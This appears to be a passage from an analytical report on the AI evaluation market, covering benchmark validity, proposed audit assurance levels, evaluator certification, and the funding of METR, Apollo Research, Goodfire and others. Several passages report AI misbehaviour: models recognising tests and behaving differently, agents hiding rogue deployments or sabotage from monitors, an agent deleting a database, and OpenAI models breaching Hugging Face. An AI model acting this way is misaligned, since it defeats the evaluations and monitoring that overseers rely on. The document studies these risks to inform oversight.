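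An evaluation can be weak because it has poor construct validity, which means that it doesn't measure what its designers claim. For example, a multiple-choice test on viruses might measure how well a model remembers textbooks, when the worry is whether the model could help somebody in a laboratory. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) examined 445 articles on AI benchmarks. According to the summary in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever test material was convenient.

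If two equally capable models each answer 100 questions and get about three-quarters of them right, their scores will differ by five points or more over a third of the time by chance. A buyer who sees 80% for one model and 75% for the other, with no margin of error, could easily mistake the gap for a real difference in capability.

Some models can also now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes. A model that behaves well only because it has recognised the test gets the same clean report as one that is safe. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Mallen, however, thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of very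 long-term goals.

Brundage and colleagues point out in their proposal for frontier audits that even an accurate result can go out of date within days or weeks. A company can change a model's instructions, filters or tools without changing the model itself, which they call "configuration drift". A test of a model that can only chat is a poor guide to how the same model will behave once it has a web browser and access to a bank account.

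Buyers can learn something from the conditions in which an evaluator worked. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that it had four business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before release, one fewer than agreed, and that it had narrowed its assessment. It disclosed this under a standard called AEF-1. According to AEF-1, independent evaluations often need at least 20 business days, so a buyer can see that SecureBio had much less time than that without having to judge its methods. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and evaluators who spoke to NPR said there were no standards for what their reports must include.

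The wider market has the same problem. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) acknowledges that the quality of the goods and services on sale is "currently unclear". It cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

Past experience is only a limited guide to a supplier's competence. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, is based on interviews with 15 people who work in or know the field. It found that methods for finding bias in older predictive systems were reasonably well established, but methods for generative models had not kept up with the models. One practitioner estimated that the methods for testing AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. A firm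 with an excellent record in auditing hiring software might therefore be a beginner at testing agents.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that buyers could use to judge how much confidence an audit can justify. Each level requires more access than the one below, and auditors have to take less on trust.

| Level | Access and time | What auditors still take on trust | Rough cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
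|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system and a few internal documents, over weeks or a few months | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–600,000 | Available |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems, internal records and staff, over months | That their samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
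| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and relevant records, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware, software and records, with surprise inspections by several teams | That nobody has a completely new way of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

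An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Testing at this level could catch an obvious danger or a basic failure in the safeguards, but not a capability that takes skill to draw out. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but could still miss a secret training run.

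The top two levels deal with companies that may be lying. AAL-3 auditors could examine anything they liked and would follow major decisions as the company made them. AAL-4 is for cases where even that is not enough, such as checking whether the United States and China were keeping an agreement on AI safety. It would need computer chips whose past use can be verified, and auditors would take some apart to look for tampering. Neither level was feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote, and their estimates of when each would become feasible assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

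The labels would help with the lemons problem, because a buyer could see why one firm quotes $400,000 and another $1.2 million. But a level describes access and effort, and two auditors with identical access may differ greatly in skill. A weak supplier could also claim a level it hadn't reached, unless somebody checked.

Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and frontier AI companies to fund the research that AAL-3 and AAL-4 need. They evidently don't expect audit fees to pay for it.

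### Who could vouch for the evaluators?

Akerlof noted several ways in which markets deal with uncertain quality. One is a guarantee, but an evaluator with $20 million can't credibly guarantee a client against a $1 billion accident. Another is a brand name, which works because disappointed customers go elsewhere, but this is little help when customers rarely find out that an evaluation was weak. The remaining option is for someone with more expertise than the buyer to license or certify suppliers.

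The British government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting whole firms. It decided to start with the professionals because it judged the market too immature for the other two. Process certification can be slow and expensive. Certification under the Common Criteria, a cybersecurity scheme, takes six months to a year on average, and an AI testing method might be obsolete by then. Certifying a method could also suggest that experts agree on it when they don't. Accrediting firms requires standards, and few exist. The national accreditation service, UKAS, was only piloting accreditation for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that Anthropic has met.

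Progress has been slow. A consortium led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, started work on building the profession in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. It has a year to produce a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills that assessors need, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. In September, the trade association techUK noted in *One year on* (2026) that the sector still had no agreed skills framework and no professional body to uphold standards.

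A professional certificate may also just shift the lemons problem to the certificates themselves, since buyers then have to tell good ones from bad ones. One interviewee with a stake in certification told Groves and colleagues that some certificates imply real ability and others "just look nice", and that it is hard to know which is which. Many interviewees agreed that somebody should run certification and suggested their own organisation. Experienced assessors with plenty of clients may not bother to get certified, in which case a certificate would be a sign of inexperience.

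Inspecting finished work is more direct. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. In the example above, a supplier saves $900,000 by selling a weak evaluation as a rigorous one. If inspectors examined one evaluation in ten and always recognised a weak one, cheating would lose money on average once the penalty, including lost business, exceeded $9 million. Losing its accreditation could easily cost a large firm that much, but a small firm might close and reopen under another name.

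This depends on the inspectors recognising weak work, and the limits of the science apply to them too. Britain is also spending some public money on improving that science. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a contract notice, shows that the department is paying the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, £10.5 million before tax to run the Centre from April 2026 to March 2030. NPL describes the Centre as a cornerstone of the £11 million innovation fund that accompanied the roadmap, so little of the fund may be left for anyone else.

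NPL scheduled the official launch of the Centre for AI Measurement for 10 November 2026. The Centre's work includes defining what a test measures, quantifying the uncertainty, and making results repeatable and comparable, according to *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*. If two evaluators follow the same protocol on the same model and their results differ by more than their stated margins of error, a buyer knows that at least one of the evaluations is flawed. This research is a public good, so it makes sense for the government to fund it. But the budget is modest, at about £2.6 million a year, and the contract requires only three research outputs annually.

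A measurement institute could also test the evaluators. It could plant a fault in a model, give copies to several firms and publish which firms found it, much as Anthropic did when it had four teams investigate a model with a hidden objective. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so a good score wouldn't prove that a firm could catch every fault. But buyers would still have something like the accuracy scores in Erlei and colleagues' experiment, and a firm could improve its score by doing research.

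### Do early standards reward box-ticking?

Standards written before the science is ready may reward paperwork. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some ISO/IEC 42001 criteria with hardly any work or an enormous amount. Several interviewees made a similar complaint about New York City's bias audits. These audits measure whether a hiring tool favours one group but not whether it picks good candidates, so a tool that chose people at random would do very well.

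Other interviewees replied that imperfect standards are still progress because they create momentum and a shared direction, and that New York's law at least made audits more normal. This argument has some merit, since regulators can tighten a rule more easily once companies are used to complying with it. But firms that have built a business on a lenient rule will have a reason to oppose a stricter one.

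If a certificate requires $50,000 of paperwork, rigorous and weak suppliers will both get one, and buyers will be no better informed. If suppliers have to find planted faults to get the certificate, a weak supplier can get one only by becoming better at finding faults. The lemons example therefore suggests that even a crude early standard is probably better than none if it tests results, but that a checklist could be worse than none if buyers mistake it for proof of quality. Many people seem ready to make that mistake. In a British survey that Groves and colleagues cite, 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools already need certification before they go on sale.

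Companies can game tests of results as well. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that made their emissions look low under test conditions, and regulators exposed it only in 2015. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, whereas some AI models already recognise tests without being programmed to. Evaluators will have to keep their tests secret and replace them often, so they will need ongoing research. Customers will fund that research only if they can tell when a test is out of date.

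## How do today's AI evaluators support themselves?

AI evaluators are funded mostly by donations and investment. Some also have paying customers, but there is no clear public example of an evaluator whose sales fund open safety research. This can be easy to miss because the figures in headlines about evaluators' money are rarely sales.

Revenue is what customers pay for a service. A grant is a gift, usually for an agreed purpose. Investment is money paid for a share of a company in the hope of a profit. A valuation is what the whole company would be worth at the price per share that its latest investors paid, and the company can't spend it. Suppose investors pay $10 million for a tenth of a firm that sells $1 million of evaluations a year. The firm then has a valuation of $100 million and $10 million of new money, but only the $1 million of revenue is evidence that customers want evaluations.

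The table compares eight organisations that evaluate AI systems or promote their evaluation. Two are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies that must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The amounts are totals raised, not annual budgets.

| Organisation | Legal form | Main sources of money | Who buys its services | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Donations: $13.6m in 2024, about $71m in commitments over six months of 2026 | The European AI Office, through a small contract | Research, risk assessments and testing software |
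| Apollo Research | PBC since January 2026 | Seed investment (amount not announced) and grants | It is developing a monitoring tool for companies that use coding agents | Research on deception and monitoring |
| Vals AI | For-profit start-up | $40m investment in August 2026 | AI developers | Test results, but not the test questions |
| Goodfire | PBC | $207m investment over three rounds | Companies and institutes that build or use models | Interpretability research |
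| Transluce | Nonprofit | Donations | No sales reported | Research and tools for examining models |
| Irregular | For-profit company | $80m investment announced in 2025 | AI developers | Some security research |
| AVERI | Nonprofit | $7.5m in donations by its launch | It promotes audits rather than selling them | Proposals for auditing |
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department | Taxes | It works for the government | Research and free testing software |

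### METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies what AI agents can do on their own and whether their developers could lose control of them. Its finances are better documented than most, partly because American nonprofits must file public tax returns. Its return for 2024 shows $13.6 million in contributions (CNBC, 2026). In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months (METR, *Updates*).

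The growth is probably smaller than it looks, because a funding commitment can cover several years. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organiser TED, raised about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). That is more than METR's total contributions for 2024, so at least some of it must count towards other years.

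METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026. If it employed 50 people at an average cost of $500,000 a year, $71 million would last just under three years. The average is a guess, but METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

Salaries are this high because METR competes with AI companies for the same researchers. In an earlier appeal for donations, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, wrote that fundraising limited its recruitment to some degree. By 2026 Barnes was telling Business Insider that METR was short of talent rather than money, and METR has since raised the $71 million. If Barnes is right, sales would help METR less than one might expect, because some of the extra income would go on outbidding other employers for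 the same few people.

METR has never accepted payment from AI companies, and it has tightened its rules on donations from their staff. When Barnes wrote the appeal, employees of AI companies could give within limits. For example, METR excluded senior decision-makers and required employees' gifts to make up less than half of its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now can't accept any donation "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

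The words "at the direction of" extend METR's rule to Anthropic employees' donor-advised funds. An employee who has put shares into such a fund no longer owns them but still advises the fund on where to give. METR can't accept those gifts, so it has ruled out much of what may become the field's largest source of donations. The rule has gaps, though. If an Anthropic employee gave to a pooled fund such as Longview Philanthropy's, and the fund's managers then chose METR, the employee would not have directed the gift. The rule also doesn't cover people who own shares in AI companies but don't work for them.

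METR says its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Several of these are outside the small group of funders that has traditionally paid for AI safety. An evaluator can therefore diversify its income somewhat without selling anything.

These donors may still have interests in common. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links between evaluators, charities and AI companies. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. The test in METR's policy on staff conflicts is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies the same test to the whole network and doubts that evaluators would pass. The links are a reason for caution,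 but Bak-Coleman doesn't identify any case of a donor changing an evaluator's findings.

METR's one known customer is the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. The office pays METR for technical advice on assessing loss-of-control risks, and METR describes this as a small part of its income. The UK AI Security Institute also gives METR money, but as a supporter rather than a customer.

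AI companies also give METR "significant free tokens". Tokens are the small chunks of text that models process, and developers normally charge for each one. METR uses its free tokens for engineering and general research as well as evaluations, so losing them would disrupt more than the assessment of one company. Barnes listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives.

Donors get a lot of published work for their money. METR found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. It also ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. It examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents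 running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes these findings and credits donors with making recent hires possible. METR has also released Hawk, its software for running large-scale evaluations, which at least one government unit uses.

Donors are also subsidising some very rich companies. METR charged OpenAI nothing for helping investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In 2026 it also published four reviews of risk reports by Anthropic, which is worth over a trillion dollars and could easily have paid. The donors presumably think the subsidy is worthwhile because it leaves METR free to criticise and the public can read the results.

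### Apollo Research

Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive their developers. It used to operate under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations on behalf of a newer project. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It had warned funders since 2023 that it might make this change.

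Apollo raised a seed round, an early investment in a new company, to build its products. The venture firm 50Y led the round, and Apollo received more offers than it accepted. Apollo named its investors but didn't disclose how much it raised. The investors include Juniper Ventures, which made the $276 billion market forecast, and Macroscopic Ventures, which Manifund's table lists as a grantmaker. Investors like these may accept a lower return because they care about safety, so their money is weaker evidence of commercial demand than the same amount from an ordinary venture fund.

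A separate product team at Apollo Research is turning the organisation's research into software. Apollo's *AI Agent Monitoring* offers Watcher, a tool that looks for dangerous behaviour by coding agents before it causes an incident. Apollo expects such tools to remain useful as agents become more capable. It also plans to expand its research. Apollo does not support itself through sales alone, and philanthropists will continue to fund part of its research and governance work.

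The new company also had to buy intellectual property from the old nonprofit. Donors had funded that work as charity, so giving it to the company for free would have enriched investors at the donors' expense. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the property and paid the nonprofit that amount, which it hasn't published. Research that has barely begun to earn money is hard to value, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the price was fair. Apollo says the nonprofit will spend its remaining funds in line with its mission, for example on research into scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers.

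To protect its mission, Apollo has reserved some board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Mission directors have one of the three current seats and will have two of six if the board grows. In either case, the other directors could together outvote them unless Apollo gives them a veto.

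Apollo continues to work with the leading developers. In 2026 it tested monitoring systems for Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents and published lessons from both pilots. In November it agreed to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to the newsletter thezvi. At $500,000 per person per year, the team's time would cost about $1 million, roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimated for a moderate-assurance audit. The published descriptions don't mention a fee, so it is unclear whether OpenAI, Apollo's investors or its donors are paying.

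### Vals AI and Goodfire

Vals AI has the simplest business. AI developers pay it to test how well their models do professional work in fields such as law, finance and software. Inc. Russia reports that its co-founder, Rayan Krishnan, compares this to a student paying the College Board to take the SAT, an American university entrance test.

The comparison with the SAT is fair in that students pay for the test and universities also use the scores, just as AI developers pay Vals and businesses also use its results to choose between models. But well over a million students take the SAT each year, so losing any one of them would barely affect the College Board's revenue. There are far fewer AI developers, and if Vals's revenue came equally from ten of them, losing one after a bad result would cut it by a tenth. Vals has also started a programme for American federal agencies, which would make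 it less dependent on developers if it grows.

Vals keeps its test questions secret so that developers can't train their models on the answers. Secrecy also gives Vals something to sell, which avoids the public-good problem, but other researchers can't check the tests or build on them. The tests cover some subjects that interest safety researchers, including biosecurity, cybersecurity and whether models respect the Geneva Conventions, but Vals's income depends on withholding material that a research group would normally publish.

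Vals's revenue has risen eightfold since 2025, according to Inc. Russia, but there is no public figure for the amount. An eightfold rise would bring revenue to $1.6 million if it started at $200,000, or to $40 million if it started at $5 million. Vals separately raised $40 million from investors in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its growth from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 doesn't prove that sales are strong, because the investment alone could pay all of them for more than four years if each costs $300,000 a year.

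Goodfire, which describes itself as a public benefit corporation, sells interpretability software and related research. It raised $7 million in its seed round and $50 million in its Series A, whose investors included Anthropic, according to its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, bringing its total to $207 million, nearly three times METR's recent commitments.

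Customers use Goodfire's platform to examine a model's internals, change its behaviour and monitor it in use. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre, as partners. Goodfire also reports halving the rate at which a language model made things up. With another partner, Prima Mente, it found a new class of signs of Alzheimer's disease by studying a biological model's internals. This kind of work may improve the tools that safety researchers use, but a hospital looking for signs of disease isn't paying to find out whether a model is deceptive.

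Goodfire promises to keep investing in basic research, and it publishes some. There appears to be no credible public figure for its revenue, so outsiders can't tell how much of that research its customers fund, or whether investors fund all of it.

OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. Its leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with the company several times in summer 2026 while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. A senior OpenAI manager proposed a purchase for more than $5 billion, or some other commercial arrangement, but the two companies didn't agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers thought it might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several developers, according to a Chinese summary of the report, IT之家's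 *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*.

The $5 billion would have gone to Goodfire's shareholders, so it doesn't show how much money the company has for research. It does suggest that a leading developer found interpretability very valuable, since OpenAI would have used the technology itself. The managers' reasoning is also encouraging. Anthropic or Google would probably not let a subsidiary of OpenAI look inside their best models, so a firm that wants to serve all of them has a commercial reason to stay independent.

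An independent company can still have close ties to leading AI developers. In November 2026, Goodfire agreed to place researchers inside OpenAI to study models during training. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire plans to publish some. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work. Anthropic also owns a small stake in Goodfire, having invested $1 million in 2025.

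### Other ways of paying

Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI models, also agreed in November to work inside OpenAI, where it will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. No fee is publicly known for this work either. Like METR, Transluce must file tax returns as an American nonprofit, so its finances should become public after a delay.

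Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a for-profit company that tests whether AI models can carry out or withstand cyberattacks. It has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2025 it announced $80 million of investment led by the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Security testing was an established business long before language models, which may explain why ordinary venture capitalists backed it.

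AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, campaigns for independent audits. Miles Brundage, lead author of the audit proposal with four assurance levels, founded it after leaving OpenAI. At launch it had raised $7.5 million towards a $13 million target meant to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies, whose money METR would refuse. Brundage presents these gifts as a sign that insiders want more accountability. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI risks and would probably benefit if more companies had to be audited.

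Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of DSIT, a government department. The government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute in 2023. The institute doesn't need fees from developers, though it does need their cooperation to test models before release. It gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. It also funds other people's research by supporting METR and organising the Alignment Project.

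Anthropic pays Accenture, a large consulting firm, for evaluation work. In September 2026 it announced that employees of Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would become embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work within an AI company and have access to some of its internal systems and staff. CNBC reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but thinks pooled or government money should fund such work in the long term. Anthropic was also talking to METR and other nonprofits that planned to use their own funds for this work.

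Some of these organisations share backers. Juniper Ventures has invested in both Apollo and Goodfire, and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, has given to both METR and AVERI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, invested in Goodfire, while his family's philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, supports METR. If a few people changed their minds, nonprofits and companies could therefore be affected at the same time, so investment diversifies the field's funding less than one would expect from the number of organisations.

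### Do customers pay for open research?

Customers fund an evaluator's research only if they pay more than it costs to serve them. Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million from customers, spends $9 million serving them and spends $3 million on research that it publishes. Customers have contributed at most $1 million to the research, so donors or investors must cover at least $2 million. To show that sales support research, an evaluator would have to publish its revenue, the cost of earning it and its research budget.

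METR comes closest to this kind of openness, but nearly all of its income comes from donations. Vals has paying customers and keeps its tests closed. Goodfire and Apollo both publish research and sell, or plan to sell, products, but Goodfire has a very large investment to spend and Apollo still relies partly on grants. This fits the idea that investors are paying for research now in the hope of a market later. If Goodfire spent $50 million a year more than it earned, the money from its latest funding round would last three years, and after that it would have to earn more, raise more investment or do less research.

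A customer could also pay for an assessment that is itself research. Apollo's tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring systems would be good examples if those companies paid for them, because Apollo published what it learned. METR's contract with the European AI Office could be another, since methods for assessing loss of control are useful well beyond one client. There is no public breakdown of who paid for what in either case, and the European contract is small.

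Evidence about evaluators' finances may become harder to find as the field grows more commercial. American nonprofits must disclose their total income and spending every year, but private companies generally don't have to publish accounts. An evaluator that becomes a company to earn more from customers can therefore stop disclosing its income.

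## When does commercial revenue pay for safety research, and when does it divert it?

In *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, makes the fullest case that an organisation can sell safety work and still do the research that matters. He published the essay alongside the news that Apollo was becoming a company, so he has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but he spends much of the essay on how it could be wrong.

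Hobbhahn defines an AGI safety product as one that makes a profit and makes artificial general intelligence (AGI) meaningfully safer. He uses AGI to mean systems that can automate AI safety research, for example by running a project that would take a human expert six months. His candidates for such products include tools for evaluating models, monitoring AI agents and examining models' internals.

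He expects companies to deploy enormous numbers of AI agents and to pay to know when they go wrong. If the methods that catch today's failures also work on much more capable systems, he argues, customers will be paying for useful safety work, and their feedback will improve it. Automating that work will take a lot of computing power, which investors can finance more easily than donors. Companies that care only about profit would probably build the tools too late, because they would react to disasters instead of preventing them, so he concludes that people who worry about extreme risks should build the tools first.

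### Do the methods carry over?

Hobbhahn says his argument depends almost entirely on his expectation that AGI will come from a version of today's technology, in which developers train a large neural network on huge amounts of data and then have it practise long tasks. If he is right, software for running evaluations will need little change, and monitors will keep working for a while even if models' reasoning becomes unreadable, because agents will still act through code and other things people can read. He accepts that anyone who thinks safety requires a theoretical breakthrough should reject the argument.

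The methods also have to carry over from common failures to rare ones. Many companies want to stop an agent from leaking private data or deleting a database, as one on the coding platform Replit did in 2025. Far fewer are trying to detect an agent that secretly works against its developer. Hobbhahn thinks some products can address both kinds of failure.

This is convincing for access controls, which keep out intruders, human or AI, but less so for monitors. An agent that deletes a database by mistake doesn't hide it, so the customer soon complains. A scheming agent would try to look normal, so if the monitor missed it, the customer might not notice anything to complain about.

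Customers may not want the improvement that matters most. Imagine a monitor that catches 95% of accidents and 20% of deliberate sabotage, in a market with a thousand accidents for every act of sabotage. Raising the detection rate for accidents to 99% would catch 40 more per thousand, while raising the rate for sabotage to 90% would catch less than one more act over the same period. Most customers would pay for better accident detection, even if one act of sabotage could do more damage than all the accidents together.

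Researchers can make up for some of the missing feedback by staging the sabotage themselves. Apollo attacked the system that monitors OpenAI's coding agent and found vulnerabilities that the two organisations are now working to fix, according to Apollo Research's *From Research to Product*. This is good evidence that work close to a product can find security problems that customers would miss, but it doesn't show whether the same methods will work on much more capable models.

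A company whose work only partly transfers to AGI safety can still contribute more than the nonprofit it replaces if it is much bigger. If a team could spend either $3 million of grants on safety research or $10 million on product development, the product is the better choice only if more than 30% of the $10 million does as much for AGI safety as direct research would. Nobody has measured this share. If it is too low, Hobbhahn says, turning research into a product distracts more than it helps.

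### Does customer feedback help?

A 2026 forum essay, *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, collects arguments from both sides. Kat Woods, a critic of for-profit safety work, thinks grants distort an organisation's aims slightly but sales distort them massively, because customers want their own immediate problems solved. She sees no use in reaching the wrong goal quickly. Dave Orr replies that nonprofits easily end up doing work that sounds good to funders but changes nothing, whereas a business soon finds out whether anyone wants what it makes.

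They are probably both right, but about different features of the same product. Customers can tell an evaluator that its monitor is slow, is hard to install or raises too many false alarms. These complaints matter for safety because people will switch off a monitor that annoys them enough. Woods's objection still holds for deceptions that nobody notices.

The essay argues that companies act on safety when harm starts to cost them money. One of its examples is xAI, whose chatbot Grok produced millions of sexualised images, many of real people. xAI restricted the image generator after California's attorney general opened an investigation. That harm was public and easy to trace to one company, so the example is better evidence that companies will pay to prevent scandals than that they will pay for research on extreme risks.

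### Does the research need investors?

In January 2026, Hobbhahn expected it to be possible to spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. He guessed that venture capital moves faster than philanthropy on average, but he also wanted philanthropists to fund this work.

The grants of 2026 have weakened this part of the case. The commitments to METR and Redwood Research show that donors can fund the lower end of Hobbhahn's range, and Coefficient Giving has shown that donors can move quickly. A computing budget of $100 million a year would still be exceptional for a nonprofit, while Goodfire raised more than that in a single round. But investors want a return, so the company eventually has to earn more from customers than the research cost.

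### How much research does revenue buy?

A simple formula gives a rough answer:

Research funded = research inside paid contracts + (revenue × profit margin × share of profit reinvested in research)

Contract research can easily matter more than reinvested profit. For example, an evaluator with $50 million in revenue and a 15% profit margin makes $7.5 million in profit. If it puts half of that into research, it spends $3.75 million. If another $4 million of its revenue pays for new methods it develops under contract, its research funding totals $7.75 million.

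A firm with the same revenue could instead treat research as an operating cost, like rent, and budget 20% of revenue for it. It would then spend $10 million on research before calculating any profit. This arrangement is better for research, but the first firm already spends $42.5 million on everything else, so it would lose $2.5 million a year if it adopted the policy without cutting other costs. To spend 20% on research and still keep a 15% margin, a firm has to hold all its other costs to 65% of revenue. That is easier with software, which costs little to copy, than with evaluations that experts carry out by hand, so an evaluator that wants a large research budget has a reason to become a software company.

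AE Studio, an American technology consultancy with about 120 staff, comes close to the first model. An older version of its website says that it reinvests consulting profits in its alignment research team, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but gives no amounts. If each member of staff brought in $250,000 a year, the margin and reinvestment rate in the example would produce $2.25 million, enough for perhaps seven researchers. A newer page calls the team "independent and grant-funded". This suggests that the profits weren't enough by themselves, though AE Studio may still be reinvesting some of them.

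Evaluation can also be a small part of an AI company's sales. The Information reported in 2025 that Weights & Biases, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, had annual recurring revenue of $50 million by December 2024, the same as the imaginary evaluator. Only 2% of that, or $1 million, came from Weave, its product for testing and evaluating models. At the example's percentages, $75,000 would go to research, which wouldn't pay for one researcher. Weave had been on sale for less than a year, but sales at specialist evaluation start-ups were modest too.

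At these rates, matching the $566 million that Manifund's grantmakers gave in 2025 would take about $7.5 billion in annual revenue. If every firm budgeted 20% of its revenue for research, $2.8 billion would be enough. How evaluators budget for research could matter as much as how fast their market grows.

### Commercial drift

Both calculations assume that the firm keeps doing safety research as it grows. Hobbhahn worries most that the firm might get "pulled sideways" into work that pays better. AI developers that buy safety evaluations also want capability tests and training environments. A training environment is a simulated setting, such as a fake office, where a model practises tasks and software scores the results. Capability tests have much the same parts, so an evaluator can turn one into the other with little new engineering.

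If a firm makes $100,000 a year in profit from each engineer working on safety evaluations and $300,000 from each one working on training environments, moving ten engineers from evaluations to environments raises annual profit by $2 million. The firm can move them one at a time, and no single move will look like abandoning the mission.

Patronus AI is the clearest documented case of commercial incentives drawing a company beyond evaluation. It sold software for checking whether AI systems make things up or give unsafe answers. In late 2025 it launched a line of training environments, which it presented as an expansion beyond its original focus on evaluation, according to VentureBeat. The company's *Introducing Generative Simulators* describes systems that generate harder tasks as a model improves, announces partnerships with model developers, and calls environments "the new oil". Patronus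 reported that its revenue had grown fifteenfold that year.

In June 2026 Glenn Solomon of Notable Capital, a Patronus investor, called demand for the simulated environments "insatiable" and said virtually every major AI lab used them (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Patronus hasn't published the revenue behind the growth figure or how much of it comes from training. The company didn't start out as a research group worried about extreme risks, so its history is evidence of what customers will pay for, but not that it abandoned a safety mission.

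Other investors have noticed the same opportunity. Fortune (2026) reported that Deeptune had raised $43 million to build "training gyms" that simulate the daily work of accountants and customer-support staff. Andreessen Horowitz led the round, but it also backed the evaluator Vals AI a few months later, so an evaluator can attract investment without selling training environments.

Leap Labs may be a case of drift into ordinary enterprise software. Its founder, Jessica Rumbelow, started it with a grant for interpretability research. The grant record, *Jessica Rumbelow*, shows that the plan was for commercial applications to sustain long-term research. According to a company profile from the AI Conference, Leap Labs is starting with customers in agricultural biology and materials science, partly as a way into the larger pharmaceutical market. This could be the original plan working if the profits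 or methods feed back into AI safety, but no public accounting shows whether they do.

Staying a nonprofit doesn't prevent drift, because staff can leave. In 2025 three researchers associated with the nonprofit Epoch AI founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for automating jobs. Fortune quoted Holly Elmore, director of the campaign group PauseAI US, calling this the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI. Other critics suspected that Epoch's research had been feeding capability work all along. Epoch hadn't changed its business, but the founders had used their experience there to start a company that many of Epoch's supporters opposed.

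One person who replied to Hobbhahn argued that start-ups usually have to change direction before they find something that sells, and that a founder with a large team and plenty of money can return to safety later. Changing direction can also increase safety funding in the meantime. If selling training environments raises a firm's revenue from $10 million to $50 million while the share it spends on safety research falls from 40% to 10%, the research budget rises from $4 million to $5 million. But the firm would also be selling tens of millions of dollars' worth of help in making models more capable, and it could postpone its return to safety every year.

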